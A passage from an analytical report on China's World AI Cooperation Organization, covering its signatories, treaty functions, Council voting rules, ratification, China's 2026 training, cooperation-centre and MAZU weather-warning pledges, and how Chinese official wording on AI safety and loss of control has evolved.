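| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven late signatories on 31 July, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam sent the chargé d'affaires from its embassy. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the total had reached 38 by 9 November, but did not name the additional country (Xinhua).

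SESEC's list includes no European Union members, nor does it include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or India. Germany, Qatar and South Korea attended the July 2025 roundtable where China invited governments to help with the preparations, but none signed. Thailand's absence is more surprising, because its prime minister spoke at the WAIC opening ceremony the morning after the signing. The other two national leaders who spoke after Xi, from Kazakhstan and Cambodia, represented countries that had signed.

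Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies. The list of signatories supports this only partly, because Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates belong to BRICS but did not sign. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization is a closer match, since all ten of its members except India signed. But it has no African members, and 13 of the 37 signatories are African.

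Magliveras thinks some governments will never want to join, if only because they already have binding AI rules, as the EU does. That can't be the whole explanation, because China has binding AI rules too, and nothing in WAICO's functions would require members to give up their own. A simpler reason for America's allies is that they are reluctant to join a Chinese-led body.

SESEC cites an estimate by the China Centre for International Science and Technology Exchange that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people. The estimate is generous, at least for population, because the share is about 40% on ordinary figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. The total of 38 countries is about a fifth of the UN's membership and far below the 143 that co-sponsored China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building. The drop is understandable, because co-sponsoring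 a resolution is free and WAICO will charge an annual contribution.

A country can sign the treaty and still join groups that China does not lead, and a government that wants both American chips and Chinese training has good reason to do so. Kazakhstan's president, Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI, according to Xinhua. Kazakhstan has also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, the OECD-linked body to which SESEC compares WAICO. Georgia and Serbia are candidates for EU membership.

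### Purposes and functions

Article 2 of the agreement sets out four purposes, in Magliveras's account: to develop people-centred AI that is available to all, to expand cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, to bridge the AI divide, and to deal with AI's risks collectively. Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and gives it six functions:

1. Build a platform that matches supply with demand among members.
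2. Improve international cooperation on capacity-building.
3. Align and coordinate AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.
4. Strengthen scientific cooperation and encourage joint work on open source.
5. Promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN process.
6. Cooperate with other international organisations.

The first three correspond, in the same order, to the goals China announced for the organisation in July 2025. The Chair's Statement omits the third from its paragraph on WAICO, but China had evidently not given up on common rules, since the treaty lists the same three things (strategies, rules and standards) that Li Qiang in 2024 and Xi in his keynote asked countries to align. The aim is milder than in 2025, when China envisaged a global framework of rules and standards. Under the treaty, members align and coordinate the ones they have.

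The treaty covers only civilian AI, following the two UN resolutions of 2024. This limit probably made signing easier, since Russia, Iran and Brazil would have struggled to agree on rules for weapons. It also means WAICO has no role in military uses of AI, the subject of China's first AI proposal to the UN, a 2021 paper.

The organisation's principles also include respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations, according to SESEC. This is further evidence that Xi left sovereignty out of the keynote for reasons of tone.

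### What WAICO cannot require

A member's firmest duties are to the organisation itself. Each member must pay its annual contribution and give at least a year's written notice before leaving. Under Article 17, leaving does not cancel what a member already owes.

The duties on AI are much weaker. Under Articles 2 and 3, WAICO is to promote, encourage, align and coordinate. These articles give it no power to inspect an AI laboratory, stop the release of a model, or make a member share chips, data or software. A member could keep Chinese AI products out of its hospitals and ministries and still meet its obligations. A developing country could not use the treaty to demand computing power from China.

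Magliveras suggests a wider role for WAICO, raising the possibility that it could produce "hard law" on AI, in the form of binding principles and guidelines, without a further treaty. This seems doubtful given the functions he lists. International organisations generally have only the powers that their members give them, expressly or by clear implication, and a mandate to build policy consensus falls well short of a power to legislate. Members could choose to bind themselves to a WAICO guideline, but it would bind them only because they had consented.

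Even binding rules would not cover most frontier AI companies, because the developers of the strongest models are American and the United States has not signed the treaty. The rules could constrain Chinese developers, but only if Beijing enforced them.

Soft influence may matter more than legal power. SESEC observes that most member states have limited technological capabilities, and it leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or, in practice, to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. A ministry with few engineers that gets its training, software and testing template from one country will probably end up with that country's standards, even if nothing requires it to. That would result more from the help than from the treaty, and other donors could change it by offering alternatives.

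### WAICO and the United Nations

The 2023 initiative supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on setting up an international institution to govern AI. Strictly, the phrase describes where governments should hold the discussions, but it may also suggest that the institution should be part of the UN. WAICO fits neither reading well, because China proposed it at its own conference, recruited members by invitation, and gave it a separate treaty.

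China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Many organisations outside the UN also follow those purposes. A UN specialised agency, such as the Universal Postal Union, has a formal agreement governing how it works with the UN. According to Magliveras, WAICO's treaty creates no comparable link with the General Assembly, which will have no say over WAICO's budget, leadership or programme.

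China can reply that it never promised otherwise in 2025, when it presented the organisation as a supplement to the UN. The treaty's fifth function is consistent with that description. SESEC also lists support for the UN as one of WAICO's three work priorities, including helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024.

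By the time of the signing, the UN had two AI bodies. The General Assembly created both on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, a month after Li Qiang proposed WAICO. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who serve as individuals and summarise the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. It is not supposed to tell governments which policies to choose. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments that companies, researchers and civil society also join. It first met in Geneva in July 2026.

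Neither body can make binding rules, and Magliveras reports no discussion at the UN of a treaty to regulate AI. He concludes that this makes projects such as WAICO considerably more important, which is reasonable. He also predicts that newcomers will try to take over a role the UN should have filled. That prediction assumes WAICO could do what the UN can't, but both face much the same obstacle, because the governments that would have to accept limits on their companies have not agreed to any.

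The two organisations overlap on capacity-building and discussion of common rules. They differ most in who takes part. The Dialogue is open to every UN member, including the United States, whereas WAICO will consist of the countries that ratify its treaty. WAICO can therefore probably reach agreements faster, but they will carry less weight.

Arindrajit Basu expects WAICO to prepare common positions for talks at the UN. The treaty gives this forecast some support, since building policy consensus among members and promoting convergence with the UN process would together be very similar to preparing common positions. Magliveras goes further and asks whether WAICO itself might take part in the Dialogue's deliberations. He also imagines that its work could serve as a basis if the UN panel ever had to draft a legal instrument, though the panel is unlikely to do so because its job is to summarise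 science.

Basu's forecast and China's claim to support the UN are compatible. Groups of countries, such as the EU and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, routinely agree on positions before UN meetings. A shared position can make a large negotiation easier and help small delegations that have nobody to follow AI full time. The danger is that WAICO's 37 other members could simply be endorsing China's positions. None of the functions in the treaty obliges members to repeat an agreed position in New York or Geneva, so their behaviour at the next sessions of the Dialogue will be a better guide to WAICO than either side's description of it.

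Guterres attended the signing as secretary-general, which gave the organisation some UN approval, but he can't commit the UN's members. He also needs China's support for the panel and the Dialogue, so he had reason to attend whatever he thought of the treaty. At the opening ceremony the next day, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" or companies and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua reported this in an article celebrating WAICO, but his argument supports the Dialogue better than it supports WAICO, because every nation already has a seat in the Dialogue.

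### The Council, the Secretariat and the budget

WAICO will have two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions of the members and elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". It can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups, and admit non-member states or intergovernmental organisations as observers. The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. Membership is open to any state, without conditions, but the Council must approve each application.

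The chair may well go to someone from outside China, given the wording on geography. That would look good but might not reduce China's influence much. The Secretariat will work all year in Shanghai, and the staff who draft an organisation's papers and run its projects often have more influence than delegates who meet once a year. It will therefore matter who leads the Secretariat and how many of its staff come from other countries. SESEC wrote after the July signings that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance.

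Article 9 allows for several sources of money, starting with annual contributions from members. These follow a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Postal Union has ten classes and an additional one for the least developed countries. WAICO may also take account of a member's level of development and ability to pay. This should keep contributions small for many members, since 11 of the 37 countries on SESEC's list were on the UN's list of least developed countries when they signed. China will therefore probably pay a large part of the total, although the agreement gives no figures.

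WAICO can also accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. It can earn revenue from cooperative projects too, which presumably means, as Magliveras suggests, that it may charge for services. The Council must approve outside contributions, which must not distort the organisation's purposes or functions.

These safeguards are sensible, but corporate donations could still create conflicts of interest. WAICO's first function is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it. A Chinese cloud company could in principle help fund the body that introduces it to health or education ministries abroad. American companies could do the same, but few are likely to try while the United States stays out of WAICO. The Council could solve this problem by barring donors from the matching in its financial regulations.

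Magliveras's account of the treaty includes none of the features that Xu's 2025 commentary for CGTN had described, such as votes for companies.

### How many votes a decision needs

The Council must first try to decide by consensus, meaning that nobody objects strongly enough to block the decision. If every effort to reach consensus fails, Article 7 allows a vote. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

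With 29 members, the two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 members attend and all vote, a decision needs 14 votes to reach two-thirds. Magliveras gives 13, but that is only 65%. With three members, the quorum is two, and both have to agree because one vote is only half. Magliveras says one vote would be enough.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
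|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |

Abstentions could change these numbers. The General Assembly's rules of procedure count only members that vote for or against as "present and voting", so an abstaining country counts towards the quorum but not towards the two-thirds. If WAICO follows the same practice and one of the 20 members present abstains, 13 of the remaining 19 votes are enough. If one of two members abstains, the other can decide alone. Both of Magliveras's figures are therefore correct if exactly one member abstains, a condition he does not mention. But they are not minimums, because seven votes would carry the decision if ten of the 20 abstained.

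The agreement uses the UN's phrase, so the natural reading is the UN's meaning. The Council could remove any doubt in its rules of procedure.

WAICO's voting rules do not give China a veto. If all 37 countries joined and voted, China would need 12 others to block a decision. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also founded, votes depend mainly on shareholdings, and China has enough votes to block the most important decisions. Equal votes make WAICO more attractive to small states and pose little risk to China, because the organisation cannot order it to do anything. A government that pays much of the budget and hosts the headquarters can also usually get its way in the consensus stage.

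### Ratification and the position in November 2026

A government that signs a treaty of this kind shows that it intends to join. It becomes a member only when it has ratified the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty has come into force. Xinhua was therefore legally a little early when it wrote that signing made the 29 countries WAICO's founding members, as was Xi when he announced the next day that the organisation had become a reality.

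China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China was the first country to do so. Article 15 requires three ratifications, so two more were needed after China's.

The WAICO treaty needs only three ratifications to take effect. A treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, needs five. Governments began signing that treaty in September 2024, and Magliveras reported almost two years later that none had ratified it. China ratified the WAICO treaty in less than four months. Several other WAICO signatories have governments that face little opposition in parliament, so the next two ratifications should not be hard to get.

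Magliveras worries that with three members, WAICO could turn into a "bilateral arrangement", and that its future would be uncertain if membership then grew slowly. His vote count for this case depends on an abstention, but the concern is fair. The first members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, set the contributions and choose the leadership before most signatories had a vote. Later members would need a two-thirds vote to amend those decisions. China could avoid the problem by waiting for a dozen or more ratifications before it calls the first plenary.

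The foreign ministry seems to want to move faster. On 9 November Guo said China would push for WAICO to begin operating, focusing on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He was still describing an organisation in preparation, and he did not name its head or give a date for a first Council meeting.

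## The training places, cooperation centres and weather warnings promised in 2026

In the official English text of his speech, Xi offered developing countries "5,000 opportunities in AI training and seminar programs", AI application centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system called MAZU for 30 countries, all within five years. When he spoke, WAICO could not yet run projects because no country had ratified its treaty, so China itself would have to provide this help. Chinese ministries were already doing some work of all three kinds, most successfully with the weather system.

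### 5,000 training places

The pledge is for 1,000 places a year across the developing world. The Group of 77 has just over 130 members, so the average country would get seven or eight places a year, or about 38 over the five years. That might cover most of the officials who work on AI in a small country, but it would hardly be noticeable in a large one such as Nigeria or Indonesia.

China has made much larger training offers before. At the 2024 Forum on China-Africa Cooperation, Xi promised African countries 60,000 training places over three years, across all subjects. That is 20,000 a year for one continent, 20 times the yearly rate of the AI pledge. AI courses probably need scarcer teachers, which would explain some of the difference. But Chinese companies have also made larger training commitments. Huawei alone has signed an agreement with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people,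 according to Yao.

It is unclear what counts as a training place. The Chinese wording refers to specialised study and training but sets no minimum duration, and recent courses have varied in length. A Shanghai course hosted by the science ministry ran from 11 to 25 April 2026 and had 21 participants from 12 developing countries, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *CGAIG Supported the Successful Hosting of the International Training Program* (2026). The foreign ministry's workshops last less than a week.

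On 8 September 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that a workshop then under way at Peking University was meant to carry out Xi's offer without delay. The report of her remarks gives no attendance figure. The two previous workshops with published figures had 37 and 38 participants. At that size, China would need about 27 workshops a year to fill 1,000 places, so it will presumably have to run larger classes or count courses from many ministries. China's weather service, for example, has trained nearly 1,000 people from developing countries since 2023.

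### What became of the 2024 promises

The only promise with a deadline in the 2024 capacity-building plan was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. Public records show far fewer than ten.

| Workshop | Dates | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| First, Shanghai | 3–6 September 2024 | Nearly 40 countries |
| Second, Tsinghua University, Beijing | 12–17 May 2025 | 37 people from 35 countries |
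| Third, East China Normal University, Shanghai | Opened 20 October 2025 | 38 people from 21 countries |

The figures for the second workshop come from Zhao's *Foreign officials commend China's leadership in AI capacity-building* (2025), and those for the third come from Yao. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs numbers the workshops this way itself, as in *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025). The first workshop took place three weeks before Wang announced the plan, so only the second and third came after the promise.

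Other courses may have counted towards the ten. China Daily (2025) reported that in June 2025 the GSMA, a trade association for mobile phone operators, and the World Internet Conference's academy ran AI training in Shanghai for officials from nine countries. But the nine included Britain and Singapore, so the training fits poorly with a promise to developing countries. There appears to be no official list of the ten. China either missed the target by a wide margin or met it with courses it did not publicly link to the plan.

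The second and third workshops were much smaller than the average of about 65 people calculated from Ambassador Fu's total. Ten workshops of that size would have provided fewer than 400 places. If China delivers the 1,000 places a year that Xi promised, the increase will therefore be bigger than it appears from Fu's average.

In most of the plan's other undertakings, China stated that it was "ready to" cooperate, which is a hard promise to break. There has been activity on several of them. Laos has developed a national language model with Chinese help. Ministers from China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed to promote a joint AI safety network, which would cover risk assessment and deepfake detection. There seems to be no published count for the promise to spread AI literacy among women and children.

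### Centres for six regional groupings

Xi promised centres with BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO), ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union and CELAC, a group of Latin American and Caribbean countries. Most developing countries belong to at least one of these groups, but Sri Lanka and the Solomon Islands, which both use MAZU, do not.

At least three of the groupings already had a centre or a plan for one.

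| Grouping | Position before the keynote |
|---|---|
| BRICS | A centre in Shanghai since January 2025 |
| SCO | A plan for a centre, announced in Tianjin in May 2025 |
| ASEAN | An innovation centre in Beijing and an application centre in Nanning |
| Arab League | No centre apparent |
| African Union | No centre apparent |
| CELAC | No centre apparent |

The China-BRICS centre gained a committee of companies in July 2025. Its first main product was a framework to guide AI companies expanding abroad, according to China Daily's *Key alliances launched to boost China-BRICS AI cooperation* (2025). The framework is useful to companies with something to export, which in this field are mostly Chinese. Its use to a health ministry in Ethiopia, for example, is less obvious.

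The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the city of Tianjin hosted the forum that produced the SCO plan. CGTN's *China invites SCO members to jointly build AI application center* (2025) presented the plan as an invitation to build the centre together. The plan covers training, industrial partnerships and open-source cooperation, but Lingua Sinica noted that the full text was still unavailable in March 2026, ten months later. Member governments that were not at the forum would therefore have had trouble finding out what the plan involved.

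Two Chinese centres for AI cooperation with Southeast Asia, one in Beijing and one in Nanning, seem to overlap. The Beijing centre opened on 24 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China-ASEAN Artificial Intelligence Industry Innovation Centre was inaugurated in Beijing*. China's industry ministry helped set it up, and its priorities include research and the use of large language models in industry, according to SESEC's *New China-ASEAN AI Cooperation Mechanism Launched in Beijing*. Two days after the opening, an alliance of companies attached to the other centre started work in Nanning, the capital of Guangxi, a Chinese region that borders Vietnam. The Nanning centre is more likely to be the ASEAN centre on Xi's list, because its name is almost the same as those of the centres he promised.

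Chinascope's *China Establishes China–ASEAN AI Enterprise Alliance to Expand Regional Cooperation* reports that Guangxi's slogan for this work assigns research to Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, integration to Guangxi, and applications to ASEAN. Chinese cities would develop the technology and Southeast Asians would use it. It is only a slogan, but it is unhelpful to a government that says it wants its partners to build their own capacity.

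The most productive centre so far may be the China-Laos AI Innovation Cooperation Center, which serves a single country. Guangxi and Laos signed an agreement to create it on 23 February 2025, according to Lingua Sinica. Yao reports that LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text, came out that September, and that the centre is also working on computing infrastructure and models for particular industries. Large commercial developers have little reason to prioritise Lao, so this is a real contribution. Yao gives no figures for the model's use or performance.

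Xi did not say who would pay for or manage the new centres. Basu expected China to use WAICO to expand its network of centres. If it does, other member countries would get some say over them through WAICO's Council. A separate UN-backed network of AI capacity-building centres had started in Geneva on 5 July, with institutions from five regions, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *UN-promoted global AI network established in Geneva* (2026). China's diplomats welcomed that network, but Xi did not mention it in the keynote.

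### MAZU in 30 countries

The China Meteorological Administration launched MAZU, a set of forecasting and warning tools, at WAIC in July 2025. The name stands for "multi-hazard, alert, zero-gap, universal" and is also the name of a Chinese sea goddess who protects sailors. The system combines images from China's Fengyun weather satellites with AI models for different timescales. One model tracks sudden storms, another takes under three minutes to forecast global weather for the next 15 days, and a third predicts longer-term climate trends, according to People's Daily Online's *AI-powered weather warnings reach across the globe* (2026).

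MAZU's cloud version gives forecasters access to Chinese data and forecasts over the internet. Countries can also have Chinese engineers adapt the system to their needs, with their weather services building it into daily work. *China's AI weather warning system Mazu expanding across Global South* (Peng, 2026) lists seven countries with an adapted version in July 2026: Pakistan, Djibouti, Ethiopia, Jordan, Mongolia, the Solomon Islands and Sri Lanka. Shanghai's weather service has also developed a version for cities, according to China Daily's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026).

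How much Xi promised depends on which version of MAZU he meant. In the English text, he pledged to "enable 30 countries to use" MAZU. More than 40 already had the cloud version, so on a loose reading China had met the pledge before he made it. The Chinese text says the system will be put into practical operation in 30 countries, and an engineer on the MAZU team has since said that the target is for customised versions, which makes it a proper commitment. By late October 2026 the customised version was running in eight countries and the cloud version in more than 50. If the eight count towards the 30, China needs to add between four and five countries a year, which looks achievable given that it reached seven in the first nine months.

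Some evidence comes from recipients, nearly all of it in Chinese state media. Sri Lanka began using its own version of MAZU in early 2026. Dulari Gangani Fernando Asurappulige, a senior official in its meteorology department, called the platform easy to use and hoped that better forecasts would reduce losses from floods and landslides. Ryan Rampersad, a trainee from Trinidad and Tobago, said it gave more precise local warnings. In Djibouti, a dockworker named Mohamed Ali can get 24 hours' notice of extreme weather by text message, according to China News Service. People's Daily Online's *China's MAZU initiative expands global access to AI-powered early warnings* (2026) reports that MAZU supported flood responses in Pakistan and helped Mongolian forecasters predict major sandstorms.

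China Economic Net's *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (2026) reports that the Chinese platform provided satellite images of Tropical Cyclone Maila as the storm approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026. The platform also provided projections of the storm's path, wind and rain from both an AI model and a conventional one.

These accounts suggest that weather services are using MAZU, while similar evidence of use is missing for many other items in China's AI diplomacy. The accounts do not show how much MAZU has improved warnings, because none compares its forecasts with the same country's earlier ones or gives a rate of false alarms. Even a good forecast saves lives only if the warning reaches people and they have somewhere safe to go.

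### AI Plus abroad and the 2026 cooperation plan

The three pledges accompany two broader documents. China proposed the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative on 23 September 2025, at a meeting on its Global Development Initiative. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), China asks all countries to run five "campaigns" that use AI for public well-being, scientific research, industry, culture and training. The initiative is an international counterpart to the domestic AI Plus policy, but it sets no adoption targets and has no money or organisation behind it.

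Its section on culture calls for AI to preserve "the diversity of world civilizations and the unique culture of different countries". Xi's third observation in the keynote is very close to this, so similar language was already in Chinese AI diplomacy ten months before he spoke.

The NDRC and other departments published the AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan on the day of the keynote. Its stated purpose is to carry out an instruction from Xi that AI should be an international public good. The plan has eight areas:

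| Area | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Data | Cross-border data flows in some fields; shared text collections in many languages |
| Computing power | Affordable computing services for developing countries; green energy for data centres |
| Open source | Shared models and tools; rules on compliance and safety |
| Applications | Cooperation in science, manufacturing, health, education, farming and government |
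| Skills | Joint training; common job standards and certificates; a response to AI's effects on employment |
| Rules and standards | International standards and ways to make national ones compatible |
| Safety | Sharing information on cyber threats; research on transparency and explainability |
| AI for good | Ethical principles; action against racism and other algorithmic bias |

The plan has no deadlines, budget or division of labour between ministries. It also does not mention the 5,000 places, the six centres or MAZU, which is odd for a cooperation plan published the same day. The drafters may have finished it before Xi's office settled the pledges, or they may have left the announcements to him.

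Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", meaning WAICO's, although the plan does not name the organisation. The sixth area is good evidence for this, because it asks for the same alignment of strategies, rules and standards that Xi requested in the keynote and that the WAICO treaty lists among the organisation's functions. But WAICO's members are supposed to set its programme through the Council. If Trivium is right, the Chinese government had drafted that programme before the Council existed.

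Computing power may be the most valuable offer in the plan. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to World Bank figures that China News Service cites. It may also be the hardest to fulfil, because China is itself short of advanced chips and its own companies can't use any computing it provides abroad. The pledges in the keynote avoid this problem, since courses and weather forecasts need comparatively few chips.

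### Whether the help creates dependence

The case for China's offer is that poor countries want training and practical tools, while the United States, the largest AI power, has focused on securing supply chains. The United States signed a joint statement on AI opportunities with 34 other countries in June 2026, as Tanner and colleagues report, but supply chains are the focus of its main programme, Pax Silica. The first project under consideration for the programme's fund is a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals through faster customs checks, starting with Panama's ports, and a weather service in Djibouti would gain little from it. Washington also left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, a body for cyber capacity-building, at the start of 2026.

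France, Germany and other donors have also financed weather warnings in poor countries since 2015 through a fund called Climate Risk and Early Warning Systems. China adds a ready-made AI system and a programme under its president's name.

Critics worry that this help could make countries dependent on China. Basu accepts that China's training and centres offer important opportunities, and that Chinese products are often cheaper and easier to install than Western ones, but argues that Beijing would probably keep control over how the underlying technology operates. Companies such as Huawei already supply critical parts of the AI infrastructure in several developing countries, which gives China leverage. The Economist has called Chinese open-source AI a "trap", according to an article from Renmin University of China (2026). The article's reply is that China has always taken a people-centred approach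 to AI, but a country can become dependent on a supplier even if the supplier's motives are good.

Chinese scholars have stated the worry more precisely than some of the critics. Yao's report for Fudan University warns that cooperation should not stop at "equipment procurement, platform access, or short-term training", because this could create new forms of technological dependency. It recommends local computing, language models and the skills to maintain them. Judging by the short courses so far, Xi's training pledge is largely what the report warns against. The cloud version of MAZU is also platform access, but the 30-country target is for customised versions.

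How serious this is depends on how easily a country could leave. A government can ignore a course it did not find useful. A weather service that loses the cloud version of MAZU can go back to other forecasts if it has kept using them. Leaving is harder once forecasters have built a customised system into their daily work, and harder still if a ministry's records are stored on a Chinese company's servers. For models, at least, Singapore's experience is mildly reassuring. Its national programme replaced Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen as the base for its Southeast Asian language model, which shows that a capable user can change suppliers, although Laos and Djibouti have far fewer engineers than Singapore.

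China seems to be moving parts of MAZU in the direction Yao recommends. At WAIC in 2026 the weather administration released an "AI Box" meant to let other countries produce their own forecasts rather than just receive Chinese ones. It also began an open-source project for a weather service based on a language model and set up a joint laboratory with Thailand.

The centres and the training warrant less confidence. The notes to Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026* record "healthy skepticism about follow-through" on all three pledges, and the seven missing workshops justify that skepticism. For a country that wants Chinese help, poor delivery may be a more immediate risk than dependence.

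## How the language on safety and human control changed

Xi discussed safety in the second observation and closing lines of his keynote, but none of his three pledges was about making AI systems safe. Most of his wording on safety comes from older Chinese documents, though the phrases "inherent and secondary risks" and "loss of control" (AI acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop) may be new.

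### Where the phrases came from

Soon after the speech, the China researcher Matt Sheehan published its English text with 29 notes on the wording, under the title *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026). The notes, which he calls a first draft, help date the phrases. He believes the formula that AI must be "always under human control" first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms from an expert committee of China's science ministry. Xi's 2023 initiative repeated it, and Chinese documents have used it since. The call for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response is newer, and Sheehan has seen it regularly only in the past year or two.

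The Politburo held two relevant study sessions before the keynote. The April 2025 session was its first on AI since 2018. Xi mostly stressed China's need for superiority in AI and for better domestic chips and software, but he also called for new AI laws and monitoring of AI's risks, according to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The January 2026 session covered future technologies in general. Arcesati writes in DigiChina's forum that Xi had already warned about loss of control at that session, though not about AI in particular.

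On 8 July 2026, nine days before the keynote, Xi told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". The words "increasingly apparent" are weak evidence for that shift, but others also noticed that he was spending more time on the subject.

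| Date | Text or speech | Wording on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The 2017 plan | "Safe, reliable, and controllable" AI; research on "robot alienation" |
| 2018 | Xi's letter to WAIC | New issues in law, security, employment, ethics and government |
| 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's committee | AI "always under human control" |
| October 2023 | The 2023 initiative | The same formula, plus testing by level of risk |
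| April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | New laws and risk monitoring |
| July 2025 | The 2025 action plan | Risk assessment, emergency response, shared safety testing |
| 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Inherent and secondary risks, "and even catastrophic risks" |
| January 2026 | Politburo session on future technologies | Loss of control over technology in general |
| 8 July 2026 | Xi's speech to scientists | An "increasingly apparent double-edged sword" |
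| 17 July 2026 | The keynote | "Inherent and secondary risks"; "measures to forestall loss of control" |

China has mostly added new terms on safety and control while keeping the old ones. It has used "controllable" throughout. Security was one of five issues in the 2018 letter and had its own section in the 2026 speech.

The Chinese government was already using the phrase "inherent and secondary risks" before Xi did. Sheehan traces it to version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a Chinese guide to AI risks and ways of managing them. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model or poor training data. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society and on how people think that may follow from misuse of AI. Xi's phrase does not include the framework's middle category, which covers problems that arise when companies build AI into networks and services. Foreign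 readers could easily have missed the term before July 2026 because the framework's official English translation omits the word for "secondary".

The 2025 action plan is much more detailed on safety than Xi's 2026 speech. As Concordia AI noted at the time, the plan proposes a global framework for sharing information about threats, more spending on research into how models reach their outputs, and ways to trace misuse. Xi mentioned none of these. His speech matters mainly for its authority. Sheehan expects people across the Chinese system to quote it in regulatory disputes and grant applications, and thinks the closing lines could greatly help researchers working on loss of control.

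### The two meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually refers to accidents and faults, such as a medical system recommending the wrong dose, and security to deliberate attacks, such as a hacker tampering with that system. Translators of Chinese AI policy have to choose one word each time, and Sheehan finds that they don't always choose logically.

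Xi used *anquan* nine times in the keynote. The official English translation always uses "security" or "secure" when he discusses the world at large, and uses "safe" and "safety" only in his paragraph on China's own AI policy. This is probably an accident of translation, but it makes security sound like a global problem and safety like something China practises at home. The Chinese uses *anquan* for both. In another translation, published by the newsletter Sinocism as *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), one of the speech's opening questions is how to guarantee "safety" when algorithms take part in decisions, where the official version has "security".

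| Chinese phrase | Close translation | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| *anquan kekong* | Safe (or secure) and controllable | "secure and controllable" |
| *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* | Risks that arise within, and risks that follow | "inherent and secondary risks" |
| *anquan dixian* | Safety bottom line | "the line of security" |
| *fangfan shikong* | Guard against losing control | "forestall loss of control" |

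The double meaning of *anquan*, which can apply to both a faulty model and an American export ban, also helps to explain why Xi complained about "overstretching the national security concept" in the middle of a passage on AI risk.

Translating "bottom line" as "the line of security" is a more serious loss. Sheehan points out that "bottom-line thinking" (roughly, preparing for the worst case) is a core theme of Chinese national security policy. A Chinese official would recognise the original phrase immediately, but the translation means very little in English.

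### The closing lines

Xi introduced his closing lines with an old saying that wise people adapt to changing times. Sheehan thinks this suggests that the speech sets out the plan for now and that China might change course if the technology changes. He admits he may be reading too much into the saying. He probably is, since Xi didn't say which policy might change, and a saying about adaptability is a natural choice for a speech about a fast-moving technology.

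In the next sentence, Xi's original Chinese ties the measures against loss of control to the pace of AI, but the official English version uses "constantly" instead. That link matters because many safety researchers worry that AI will improve faster than people's ability to oversee it.

In *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about losing control of AI, quotes the sentence as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI shortens the English so that the "staggering speed" of AI leads directly to loss of control. The cut happens to bring the quotation closer to the Chinese grammar, but it also removes the passage's other two duties, keeping AI's direction beneficial and regulating it precisely. This makes Xi sound more preoccupied with loss of control than he was.

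The Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, does not specify who loses control or of what. Because AI is the topic of the sentence, the natural reading is loss of control over AI, but the word can describe a runaway model, a malfunctioning factory or a government that can't keep up with its technology companies.

### What "controllable" can mean

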